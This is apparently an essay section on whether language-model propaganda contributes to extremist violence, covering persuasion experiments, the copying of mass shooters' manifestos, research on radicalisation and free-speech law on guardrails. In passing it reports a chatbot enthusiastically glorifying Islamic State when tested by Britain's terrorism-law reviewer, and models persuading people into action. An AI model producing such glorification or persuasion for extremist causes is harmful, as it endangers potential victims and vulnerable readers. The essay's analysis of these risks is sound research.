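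These experiments also help separate credibility from persuasion. In the 2024 study, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations also work when people think the AI is human. Whether the AI looks neutral seems to matter more than whether it looks human. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. A manifesto is openly partisan, so it probably fails to persuade some readers whom a seemingly impartial chatbot could have persuaded.

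### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), is one of the few studies to measure behaviour. The researchers had models talk to British adults about eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The two experiments had 14,779 participants. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

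They then checked whether the versions of the conversation that changed the most opinions also produced the most signatures, and found no correlation in either experiment. In the second, they gave models eight strategies, and the one based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others, which included appealing to people's emotions and identity and asking them to plan exactly how they would act.

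Opinions also changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already had. This makes opinion surveys a poor way to estimate the danger of extremist propaganda. A survey might show little change in a sympathiser's views even though a model has made the sympathiser readier to act.

But the acts in the experiment were easy. A slightly harder task let participants click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model persuaded people to give away an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, three times what professional fundraisers achieved, but about four and a half months later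 neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Concern for reputation may matter as well as effort. In the last of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models substantially raised belief in a conspiracy when they argued for it, but none of the three produced a statistically significant increase in the share of people who would post in its favour. Arguing against a conspiracy changed people's posts much more. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about claims that could damage their reputation. Someone who hesitates even to post a belief is far from acting on it violently, although in a closed group where everyone agrees, voicing the belief could improve their reputation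 instead.

### Why nobody tests violent extremism directly

No experiment covered here tries to persuade people into violent extremism, and it is hard to see how an ethical one could. A successful attempt would harm participants and endanger other people, and the researchers couldn't be sure that a correction afterwards would undo the harm. The existing studies stop well short of this and still took precautions. Goldstein and colleagues submitted their use of foreign propaganda to two ethics boards and told respondents afterwards where it had come from. Costello and colleagues used imaginary posts because they didn't want anyone to publish conspiracy theories because of the study.

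An effect on recruitment to violent groups would also be hard to detect because so few people join them. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would join a violent group in a given year, and that exposure to a model's propaganda doubled the risk. A trial would need about 2.4 million people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest experiments described here, three by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, had fewer than 77,000 participants in total.

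Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as opinions on policy, conspiracy beliefs and petitions. With these they can learn whether models argue well and which methods work best. They can also compare a model fairly with a human propagandist, because both face the same readers and questions. But an answer on a 100-point scale is poor evidence of how many readers would become dangerous.

The definition of radicalisation that McGuffie and Newhouse take from Denmark's security service helps to explain why. It describes a person who increasingly doubts the existing order, adopts a one-sided worldview, builds a new identity around it, feels personally responsible for changing things, and becomes willing to use violence. A survey experiment can detect a small change in worldview, but it lasts only a few minutes, which is too short for anyone to form a new identity or give up their friends. Researchers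 also pay the volunteers to read attentively, and many would never have opened the text otherwise.

Propaganda with a small average effect could still be harmful. Violence is so rare that a model could leave almost everyone unmoved and still contribute to an attack by affecting a handful of isolated or angry people, whom a survey average would not reveal. The experiments are compatible with a serious danger and with almost none, so any estimate of the violence in *H* has to come from other evidence.

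### Manifestos or conversation

The results give more reason to worry about chatbots that argue with people than about mass-produced manifestos. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message, and the models' advantage over human experts came from answering quickly and at length. McGuffie and Newhouse were impressed by GPT-3's manifestos, but wrote that radicalisation and recruitment generally happen through social contact. They also warned about forums full of synthetic members, who would make a small movement look large and give newcomers the company they wanted. The later experiments support that fear better than the one about manifestos, although they tested single chatbots, not forums.

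Written text had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation in the 2025 experiments, so a message could change as much opinion in total if it reached about one and a half times as many people. It could easily do so, because any number of people can read the same text, whereas a chatbot has to get each person to talk to it. Participants in the debating experiments typically talked for 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do that unpaid.

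The comparison may also be unfair to long texts. A 200-word message has room for only a few claims, while an unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the 2026 experiments. Conversation may persuade better partly because people read more. When the researchers restricted the model to short replies, it wrote only about 350 words per conversation and still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, which suggests that the exchange itself also helps. None of these experiments compared a long manifesto with a conversation containing the same claims.

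Most readers of manifestos already sympathise with the cause, so prompting them to act may matter more than changing their opinions. The petition experiments had no group that only read a text, and it is therefore still unknown whether a model's manifesto would move sympathisers to act.

A group that cares about its doctrine can correct a manifesto before publishing it, but it cannot check every reply from a chatbot that answers within a second. Readers would see mistakes like those that an expert had to remove from the synthetic ISIS paragraphs. Established members would probably notice them, but newcomers might not.

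## Whether extremist writing leads to violence

Premise 3 is that extremist writing contributes to violence. Some attackers have certainly read a great deal of it, but what the reading did to them is much less clear. A text could play any of four roles:

- conversion, in which a reader with no extremist views adopts them;
- hardening, in which a sympathiser becomes more committed or more willing to accept violence;
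- script, in which someone already inclined to attack finds an example to follow and a promise of fame;
- justification, in which an attacker uses a text to explain the attack to the public.

When an attacker uses a text only to justify killings they would have committed anyway, the text adds nothing directly to *H*, the violence that model-written text causes. But if the attacker leaves the text behind, the next attacker can use it as a script.

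### From Norway to Buffalo

In July 2011 a far-right extremist killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting at a political youth camp. He also published a long compendium of ideology and practical advice, and had copied parts of it from the Unabomber, an American who mailed bombs. In March 2019 a gunman who counted the Norwegian attacker among his main inspirations killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and also published a manifesto.

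Amarasingam, Argentino and Macklin (2022) report in *The Buffalo Attack* that within seven months of the Christchurch attack, people who claimed it as inspiration carried out attacks in Poway and El Paso in the United States, Bærum in Norway, and Halle in Germany. Together with the Christchurch gunman, they killed 78 people.

In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He left a 673-page diary and a 180-page manifesto that was mostly copied. Amarasingam and colleagues report that 67% of the manifesto was identical to the Christchurch gunman's. The New York Attorney General's investigators put the overlap at 63%, with 23% copied word for word, according to ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds*. Montclair State University's *Study* (2023) covers only the sections that gave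 reasons for the attack, and traces at least 82% of that text to other sources, with over 56% from earlier attackers and another 26% from white supremacist websites. Its figure is higher partly because it leaves out the practical advice, which the attacker mostly wrote himself. He thought the Christchurch gunman had already expressed the ideology as well as anyone could.

The later attackers copied the Christchurch attack as well as the wording of its manifesto. Amarasingam and colleagues describe a "cultural script", a term the sociologist Ralph Larkin used for school shootings modelled on Columbine. In this script, the attacker tries to exceed the Christchurch death toll, honours earlier killers and hopes to inspire the next one. Publishing a manifesto has become part of the script, and several attackers also tried to broadcast the killing.

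The choice of victims varied much more. The Christchurch and Bærum attackers targeted Muslims, the Poway and Halle attackers Jews, the El Paso attacker Mexicans, and the Buffalo attacker Black people. Attackers could use the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that other groups are replacing white people, to justify all these choices. Amarasingam and colleagues call it an empty vessel that each believer fills with his own hatred.

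Attacks also bring the texts most of their readers. *Monster or Hero?*, a study of far-right reactions to the Norwegian attacker between 2011 and 2021, found that Western Europe's far right rejected him, so his compendium evidently did not persuade the movement closest to him. His support came from Russia and, later, from online subcultures that had begun in the United States. The French writer Renaud Camus coined the phrase "great replacement" before the Christchurch attack, but ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, credits the attack with bringing the theory into mainstream conversation. People have searched for it on Google steadily ever since.

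The Buffalo attacker thought broadcasting his attack would be as important as his writing. He said he had watched the Christchurch video before looking for the manifesto, and he believed an earlier American attacker had less influence because he did not broadcast. Only 22 people saw the Buffalo attack live, but copies of the video on one website received more than three million views.

He had reasons to exaggerate Christchurch's influence on him, since the connection gave him status and he intended to publish the diary. Still, the diary is unusually good evidence about the role of fame. He postponed the attack several times, wrote that he did not want to do it, and considered suicide instead. Yet he also wrote more than a dozen times that he could not turn back, and he apologised to the diary's future readers for the delays, although nobody else could read it yet. Amarasingam and colleagues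 think this imagined audience helped keep him committed to the attack.

The evidence that writing converts people to extremism is weaker, and it suggests that other material matters more than manifestos. He said he became a racist over months of seeing memes, charts and short posts on the forum 4chan. The manifestos seem to have influenced him later, when he was deciding how to act on beliefs he already held.

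This history also starts with the attackers and works backwards. Nearly all the people behind those three million views did nothing violent, and we cannot learn why by studying only the attackers.

### What reviews of exposure have found

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) is a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration. It combines 53 studies from before August 2020 to compare people who have seen radical material with people who have not. It distinguishes cognitive radicalisation, meaning support for political violence or willingness to use it, from behavioural radicalisation, meaning involvement in such violence.

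Only four of the studies were experiments. In those experiments, a single exposure raised cognitive radicalisation by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. For people with aggressive personalities, the estimate was 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

These experiments are a poor test of the effects of extremist writing. One used a six-minute Islamic State propaganda video. The others used news stories, political messages or film clips, and none used a manifesto. Each also tested a single exposure, whereas the Buffalo attacker had spent months on 4chan.

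The other 49 studies were observational, and most were surveys. They measured the correlation between people's media use and radicalisation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.01 for television and higher for radical content online, whether people had come across it (passive exposure) or had looked for it or engaged with it (active exposure).

| Radical content online | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical violence |
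|---|---|---|
| Passive exposure | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Active exposure | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so even the largest of these, 0.28, corresponds to only about 8%. Few things predict violence much better, though. In an earlier review, radical attitudes had a correlation of 0.30 with radical violence.

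The figure for passive exposure and violence is probably too high to apply to extremist writing. Two of the four estimates behind it are for social media use in general, and the two for radical content average 0.17. Studies that compared terrorists with other people gave 0.13, while those that used people's reports of their own violence gave 0.32. With so few studies, these differences may be due to chance.

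### Readers who were already different

None of these correlations shows that the content caused the radicalisation. People who look for extremist material already differ from people who don't, a problem called selection.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading selection can be. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are attracted to political violence. Sixty of them read extremist texts, and so do 198 of the other 9,900 residents. Even if the texts have no effect on anyone, a survey would find that 23% of readers are attracted to violence, compared with 0.4% of non-readers.

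Passive exposure does not remove the problem, because people rarely come across a jihadist magazine unless they already spend time where such magazines circulate. Correlations with radical attitudes also differ by type of material. In two studies, they were 0.27 and 0.29 for seeking out the magazines of Islamic State or al-Qaeda, but only 0.16 for seeking out beheading videos. The magazines may be more persuasive, but reading one also takes more commitment than watching a clip, so their readers were probably more radical to begin with.

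Wolfowicz and colleagues consider it equally possible that the content radicalises people and that radicalisation leads people to the content. Thrill-seeking or poor self-control could also lead to both. One study in the review followed people over time and controlled for their earlier beliefs and the violence they had seen in the media. It found no relationship between exposure to the content and later radical attitudes. A single study is not conclusive, but research on media and crime in general also tends to find much smaller effects once it controls for such differences.

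Extremist texts can still do harm even if they mostly attract readers who are already sympathetic. An angry person may look for material that confirms the anger, become angrier, and look for more. Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that the internet may mainly amplify radicalisation in this way, by giving people who are already radical, or becoming so, content and company that confirm their beliefs, rather than by converting people who are not.

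### What convicted extremists did online

*Identifying distinct types of internet use* (Schumann, Kenyon and Binder, 2025) compared convicted extremists with one another, using prison and probation risk assessments of 377 people in England and Wales. These came from a set of 490 that covers almost everyone convicted of extremist offences there between October 2010 and December 2021, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

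Of the 377 people, 109 had planned or committed an attack. The share who had done so was 86% among those who had used the internet to learn about targets or methods, 30% among those who had only read about ideology or extremist groups, and 21% among those who had posted propaganda or talked to fellow extremists. Assessors rated the three groups about equally committed to their cause and about equally extremist in outlook.

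The 86% is less surprising than it looks because it comes from only about 33 people, and researching a target is often part of planning an attack. The 21% is probably low partly because spreading terrorist propaganda is itself a crime, so many people in that group may have had no other conviction. Reading about ideology was common in all three groups, so it is a poor way to tell attackers from other convicted extremists. The study cannot show whether this reading had made them extremists, because it included nobody who had read the material but had not been convicted.

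Among those sentenced between 2019 and 2021, 59% had radicalised mainly or entirely online. Earlier research on the same population, which Schumann and colleagues cite, found that people radicalised this way were less involved in their cause than those with face-to-face contacts and had less intent and ability to attack. Online material may therefore draw in more people, but most of them may not become as committed or as dangerous as those radicalised in person.

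### A small effect on many readers

In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues pose two questions that any account of extremist violence has to answer: why do most people who live in the same conditions as extremists never radicalise, and why do most who do radicalise never turn to violence? Because so few people turn to violence, the harm a text does depends on how many people read it and how much it changes each reader's very small risk of doing so.

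Let *N* be the number of people who read extremist text that they would not otherwise have read, *b* their average yearly risk of committing an attack if they had not read it, and *k* the proportional increase in that risk from reading it. The expected number of extra attacks a year is *N* × *b* × *k*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *N* is 2 million and *b* is one in a million, so these readers would commit two attacks a year without the text.

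| Increase in risk (*k*) | Added yearly risk per reader | Expected extra attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 50 years |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 5 years |
| 100% | 1 in 1 million | 2 every year |

The effect on each reader is tiny in every row, but the total ranges from zero to two attacks a year. As with recruitment to violent groups, no realistic trial could show which row is correct.

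The example also treats all readers alike. Suppose instead that 20,000 of the 2 million are sympathisers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of committing an attack in a given year, and that the rest have practically no chance. The sympathisers then account for the two expected attacks. Doubling their risk would add two more, while doubling everyone else's would add almost none. A private channel with 20,000 sympathetic members could therefore be far more dangerous than a post that 2 million uninterested people scroll past.

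But sympathisers are also the most likely to have already read a lot of this material, so one more text may barely change their risk of becoming violent. Few readers are highly susceptible, and the largest audiences are mostly indifferent. People who worry about the flood of text often overlook this and imagine both a large readership and a large effect on each reader.

### Which roles more text could enlarge

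Large amounts of new extremist writing would do little to help attackers justify violence, because an attacker needs only one manifesto and can copy most of it from earlier writing, as the Buffalo attacker did.

More people could be converted if the new text reached enough readers who had never seen such material, especially in languages that a movement had not used before. The evidence that this would lead to violence is weak. A single exposure has little measurable effect, and a new convert is still far from carrying out an attack. A forum that kept newcomers reading for months would be more worrying than any number of separate manifestos, because it would more closely resemble how the Buffalo attacker says he became a racist.

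A model is more likely to strengthen the script by praising past attackers than by writing more manifestos. A thousand manifestos by people who have attacked nobody would add little, because they would offer no new killer to imitate. According to ASIS International, the New York investigators noted that extremist forums had celebrated the Christchurch gunman as a cult hero. A model could write such tributes endlessly, and could also encourage a potential attacker as an admiring crowd would. The Buffalo attacker apparently felt bound to an audience he only imagined, and someone like him might find it even harder to disappoint an audience that answered. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

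More extremist text could most plausibly have an effect by hardening people who already sympathise. They look for this material, and a small increase in risk matters most among them. In the petition experiments, too, most of the signatures that models obtained came from people who already supported the cause. A model could give sympathisers new material every day in their own language and slang, and we can learn little from single-exposure experiments about the effects of reading such material for months.

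Even so, more extremist text can harden sympathisers only if they read more of it, or if the new text affects them more than what they would have read instead. Another thousand texts would make little difference to someone who already has more than they could finish. The danger is greater for sympathisers who now find little in their own language, or who would soon lose interest if new material stopped appearing.

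## The comparison with books

Extremist sympathisers had plenty to read before anyone built a language model, and much of it was in books. Critics of guardrails often build an argument on that history:

- Books spread extremist ideas cheaply and widely.
- Free societies mostly do not build limits into printing.
- A language model is another technology for spreading information.
- So free societies should not build limits into language models either.

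People who make this argument can accept that some extremist books have contributed to murders and still say that controlling what people print would be worse. They think *C* was larger than *p* × *H* for printing and expect the same of models. The argument fails if free societies did in fact limit printing, or if models differ from books in a way that changes one of those quantities.

Mchangama, in *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*, suggests that generative AI may be the most consequential communications technology since the printing press. Tone (2026) makes the comparison most fully in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for FIRE, an American free speech organisation. The article starts with two people who picked mushrooms using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate some that the book wrongly described as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher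 and lost. The court held that the law on defective products covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that the publisher had no duty to check whether those ideas were correct. Other courts reached similar conclusions about Dungeons & Dragons, violent video games and an Ozzy Osbourne song.

Tone argues that a model, like a library, holds generations of public knowledge and delivers any part of it on request, so text that the law would protect in a book should have the same protection when it comes from a model. Models may even need more protection than books, because developers, unlike publishers, cannot read all the text before it goes out. If courts made developers pay for harmful answers, developers would have to block whole subjects to be safe.

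### Two notorious books

Books have spread extremist ideas. Berger links one novel, *The Turner Diaries*, to more than forty attacks and hate crimes. The novel is presented as a found document. Levenson, in *Grievance, Pseudohistory, and AI*, describes it as part prediction and part manual, one of a long line of such books that began before the American Civil War.

*The Anarchist Cookbook* is mostly about methods, so it is better evidence about attack planning than about ideology. But its history shows how little control an author has over a published text. According to Newsday's *William Powell, author of The Anarchist Cookbook*, Powell compiled it at 19 from military documents and pamphlets in the New York Public Library. He later regretted it. News Sniffer's *Why the author of The Anarchist Cookbook wants it taken off*, an archived news article, reports that in the mid-1970s he asked the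 publisher to withdraw it, but the publisher held the copyright and refused. In 2013, after a student who had reportedly been reading the book carried out a shooting at a Colorado high school, Powell again called for it to go out of print. By then other people had posted their own versions online under the same title.

A developer who publishes an open-weight model and later regrets it cannot recall the copies, much as Powell could not. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change what the model will write at any time.

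Printing made both books cheaper to copy, but somebody still had to write them. A language model makes the writing cheaper too.

### Presses and newspapers in the nineteenth century

Modern terrorism began in the second half of the nineteenth century, when would-be attackers gained dynamite and their movements gained the telegraph and fast steam-powered presses. Anarchists published newspapers that praised assassinations. In 1881 an English jury convicted the German anarchist Johann Most for celebrating the murder of Tsar Alexander II in his London paper, *Freiheit*. After his release he moved to New York and published the paper there.

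Critics of guardrails can point out that governments prosecuted Most but did not restrict the printing press. Free societies survived the anarchist bombings without presses that blocked anarchist articles. Ordinary newspapers probably gave the bombers more publicity by reporting the news than anarchist papers did, and few people today would want governments to have stopped that reporting.

Supporters of guardrails can reply that cheap printing did help terrorist movements, so people were right to worry about it. Prosecution was also possible because Most wrote under his own name and published from a known address. Someone who gets a manifesto from a model and posts it anonymously is harder to prosecute, although anonymous pamphlets caused the same difficulty. Most's move to New York, an early case of substitution, helps neither side much. A refusal by one AI company could fail in the same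 way.

### How free countries treat extremist texts

Many free countries restrict extremist texts. After the Second World War the state of Bavaria held the copyright in Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and used it to prevent new German editions, although Germans could still own and sell old copies. The copyright expired at the end of 2015. A few days later the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition with about 3,500 scholarly notes. The edition sold around 85,000 copies in its first year. German law against inciting hatred still applies to anyone who publishes the book as propaganda.

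New Zealand went further after the Christchurch attack. In March 2019 its chief censor classified the gunman's manifesto as objectionable, making it a crime to possess or share, though researchers and journalists could apply for exemptions. The ban did not apply abroad, and three years later the attacker in Buffalo, in the United States, copied most of the text.

British law treats practical information and ideology separately. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* extended the offence to viewing such information online. But the Court of Appeal held in 2008 that the information must offer practical help, so a text that merely encourages terrorism does not count. Under the *Terrorism Act 2006*,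 a person who distributes a publication that encourages terrorism commits an offence if they intend that effect or are reckless about it. A bookseller could therefore go to prison for selling a manifesto, even though the customer may lawfully own it.

Free societies do restrict some extremist books, but they have mostly left the printing press alone, for two possible reasons. One is principle. England required official approval before printing until 1695, and people have generally regarded the end of that system as a victory for liberty. The other is that a press cannot distinguish a call to murder from a sermon, so nobody could have built one to block either kind of text.

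Many colour photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, which they identify by a pattern in the design. Hardly anyone objects, because the machine can identify a banknote reliably and few people have a good reason to copy one. Extremist text is much harder to identify, and historians, novelists and moderators have good reasons to work with it. The photocopier example shows that a built-in limit can be acceptable in a free society, but only in a case where *C* is close to zero.

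### Advocacy and assistance in American law

The United States protects extremist writing more than most democracies do. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court considered the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television reporter to a rally. Film of the rally showed hooded men, some of them armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, the leader warned of possible revenge if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

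The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Ohio's law had also applied to anyone who published or circulated a book containing such advocacy, so the ruling protects publishers as well as speakers. A manifesto that strangers might read next week or in ten years will rarely meet the imminence requirement. Most of the extremist content that guardrails would block is therefore legal for Americans to write themselves.

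Practical help is different. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a manual for contract killers called *Hit Man*. James Perry had followed its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse on behalf of the boy's father. The families sued the publisher, Paladin Press. For the purposes of the ruling, Paladin conceded that it had helped Perry and had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech still barred the suit.

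The Fourth Circuit disagreed and let the case go to trial. It held that the First Amendment does not protect someone who deliberately helps others commit a crime, even if the help is a book. It also said that the Constitution may protect a publisher who merely knows or could foresee that some reader will misuse the information. Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit*, which criticised the decision, noted that Paladin's concessions had made it easier for the judges to rule against the company.

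Neither part of the ruling gives much support to limits on ideological text. The case was about instructions, and the court still treated abstract advocacy as protected. The developer of a general-purpose model also does not intend to help murderers. Tone adds that such a developer can hardly foresee a particular crime, unlike someone who publishes a guide for Islamic State on blowing up a named building.

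### From the pen to the ghostwriter

The claim that a language model is just another information technology is too vague to settle whether it should have guardrails, because pens and publishers both spread information and we treat them very differently. It helps to ask who composes the text, who can decline to produce it, and who is responsible for it.

| Case | Who composes the text | Who can decline | Who answers for the text |
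|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | The writer | Only the writer | The writer |
| Word processor | The writer | In practice, only the writer | The writer |
| Photocopier | The author of the original | The user or the machine's owner | The author, and whoever distributes the copies |
| Library | The authors of its books | The librarian who chooses the stock | Mainly authors and publishers |
| Publisher | The author, with an editor's help | The publisher | The author and the publisher |
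| Ghostwriter for hire | The ghostwriter, to the client's instructions | The ghostwriter | The client in public, and in law sometimes both |
| Hosted model | The model, to the user's instructions | The host, by means of guardrails | The user who publishes it; the developer's liability is unsettled |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | The model, to the user's instructions | Only the user, once the guardrails are gone | The user who publishes it |

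A model that writes a manifesto is most like a ghostwriter in how the text is composed. The user supplies a theme and perhaps a few examples, and the model generates the arguments and the words. A pen or a photocopier contributes no sentences, and a librarian can fetch only what somebody has already written.

But the same model can resemble several of these cases, depending on the task. When it corrects the spelling in a user's essay, it is like a word processor. When it explains what *The Turner Diaries* is about, it is like a librarian, and Tone's comparison fits well. The comparison fits badly when the user asks it to write a new manifesto. So a guardrail could reasonably allow a model to explain an extremist text but not to write a new one. Translation is harder to place, because a translator writes every sentence but doesn't come up with the argument.

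Few people would say that a ghostwriter wrongs a client by refusing to write a racist manifesto, which supports letting a company put guardrails on a model it hosts. But an American ghostwriter who accepted the job would usually break no law, so the comparison does not support a legal duty to refuse, at least in the United States.

The main difference between a model and a ghostwriter is that a court can punish a ghostwriter who knowingly helps with a crime, but it cannot punish a program. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, tested chatbots by posing as an ordinary member of the public. Sims reports in *Radicalisation threat posed by AI chatbots must be countered* that one of them enthusiastically glorified Islamic State but committed no crime because it was not human. If a user had published the same words, prosecutors would have had someone to charge.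 This legal gap therefore mainly concerns private conversations and does not affect manifestos that people post.

### Five claimed differences

Supporters of guardrails usually claim that a model differs from a book in five ways: it writes to order, replies, adapts to the reader, works in private and needs no willing accomplice. These differences are real, but not all of them matter to the argument about manifestos.

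A model writes on request, so a user can ask for a text about a grievance no author has covered, or in a language an extremist movement has never used. Critics reply that extremists already have more text than they can read. This is a good reply except where a movement has little text in its readers' own language.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model is more persuasive in conversation than through written messages. Tone suggests that a chatbot in conversation is less like a book than like a stranger giving advice. American courts generally presume that adults can judge such advice for themselves. In 1959 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a man who taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench owed him no duty of care, although the visitor drowned. The comparison with a stranger is fair for a single conversation, but no stranger can talk to a million people at once.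 A published manifesto does not answer its readers, even if a model wrote it, so they receive it as they would a printed pamphlet.

Levenson argues that readers usually recognise extremist books and websites as hateful at once, whereas AI-generated material could adapt, moving from mild to extreme so gradually that they would not notice. But Levenson also cites Berger's observation that *The Turner Diaries* saves overt racial slurs for its second half, when readers might have become used to its message. So it seems print can also escalate gradually, though less flexibly. In the persuasion experiments, tailoring arguments to individuals also had little benefit. The adaptation that matters is probably putting the material into the right language and slang.

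Privacy is a poor reason to treat models more strictly than books. People read books in private too, and free societies value that. The US Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state has no business telling a man alone at home what he may read. A hosted chatbot is less private than a book bought with cash, because the company can keep a record of the conversation. Only a model running on the user's own computer is comparably private.

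For a small group, the most important difference is that a model removes the need for an accomplice. Someone who wanted a polished manifesto in three languages once needed a writer and two translators, any of whom might have refused, argued or gone to the police. Isolated extremists who write poorly no longer face that obstacle when a model will do the work. A guardrail on a hosted model restores some of it, but only a little if they can use an unguarded model instead. Critics can reply that large movements have plenty of volunteers, and that troll farms found people to write propaganda for a few dollars an hour. Many lone attackers have also written manifestos without help.

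### Whether the Constitution protects a model's output

American courts have not decided whether text written by a model is speech under the First Amendment. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if they rule that it is not, officials would have almost limitless power over the information AI systems provide.

FIRE filed the brief in a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company asked the court to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in 2025, saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. But *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled, so no higher court decided how these two positions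 fit together.

The judge's doubt was about human intention. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, she drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human really makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model determine which posts are hateful. A chatbot's developer likewise doesn't choose the chatbot's individual sentences. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the decision with one from a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

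Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons for thinking the judge was wrong. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. Barthold argues that if readers have a right to a foreign government's propaganda, they also have a right to a chatbot's answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because people wrote the propaganda, and Barthold acknowledges that the court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing somebody else's right to speak.

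Barthold's other reason is that developers make expressive choices when they select training text, set a model's aims and design its guardrails. Jackson Pollock's paintings have constitutional protection even though he did not know where every drop of paint would land. This reasoning seems stronger for guardrails than for the text a model produces. A company that decides its model will not write manifestos has made a deliberate choice about expression, but if the model writes one anyway, it is hard to call that text the company's message.

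The dispute matters less for published manifestos than for conversations. If an American asks a model for a manifesto and posts it under his own name, he adopts its words as his own, and the *Brandenburg* test would very probably protect him as much as if he had written it himself. It is still uncertain whether the state may intervene earlier and require the developer to refuse the request.

First Amendment protection would not rule out all legal responsibility either. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) argues that the law could still punish output that the amendment does not cover. Tone cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so more rulings are likely.

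### A state ban and a company's refusal

The usual comparison with books does not distinguish between a government banning a text and a company declining to write one. New Zealand's ban applies to everybody in the country and carries criminal penalties. An AI company's refusal to write a manifesto carries no criminal penalty, and the user can still write it or ask someone else. Publishers also routinely reject manuscripts, and people don't regard this as the end of press freedom.

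Barthold, who opposes nearly all government control of model output, accepts this distinction and considers guardrails a form of editing that the First Amendment protects. *Moody* concerned attempts by Florida and Texas to control how social media companies moderate their sites. A majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a company's decisions about what to show, including decisions to disfavour posts that support Nazi ideology, are editorial choices. Barthold concedes that the Court did not strictly need this part of the opinion to reach its result. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, though, a state could not force a developer to let its model write Nazi propaganda. People who defend models by comparing them to books would then also be defending the developer's right to install guardrails.

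The comparison therefore supports less than people often conclude from it. It is a good argument against a law requiring models to refuse lawful ideological writing, particularly in the United States, but a poor one against a company's choice to refuse. However, having the right to refuse does not give a company a reason to do so, and a refusal that prevents no violence still hinders historians and novelists.

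Some free speech advocates worry about voluntary guardrails too. TIME's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* warns that they could hide information and enforce conformity, and that the danger is greater when a few companies supply most of the models people use. Political pressure may also make a refusal less voluntary than it looks. Mchangama describes a Senate hearing at which a Google executive explained that language models sometimes make things up. Senator Marsha Blackburn, outraged that Google's model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her, replied that the company should shut it down. Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, although no law required it to.

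Governments have also tried to impose guardrails openly. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party. If a court orders a company to make its model refuse certain requests, the refusal is more like the press licensing that England gave up in 1695 than a publisher's decision about a manuscript, because the state would be setting conditions on the model before anyone had written anything.

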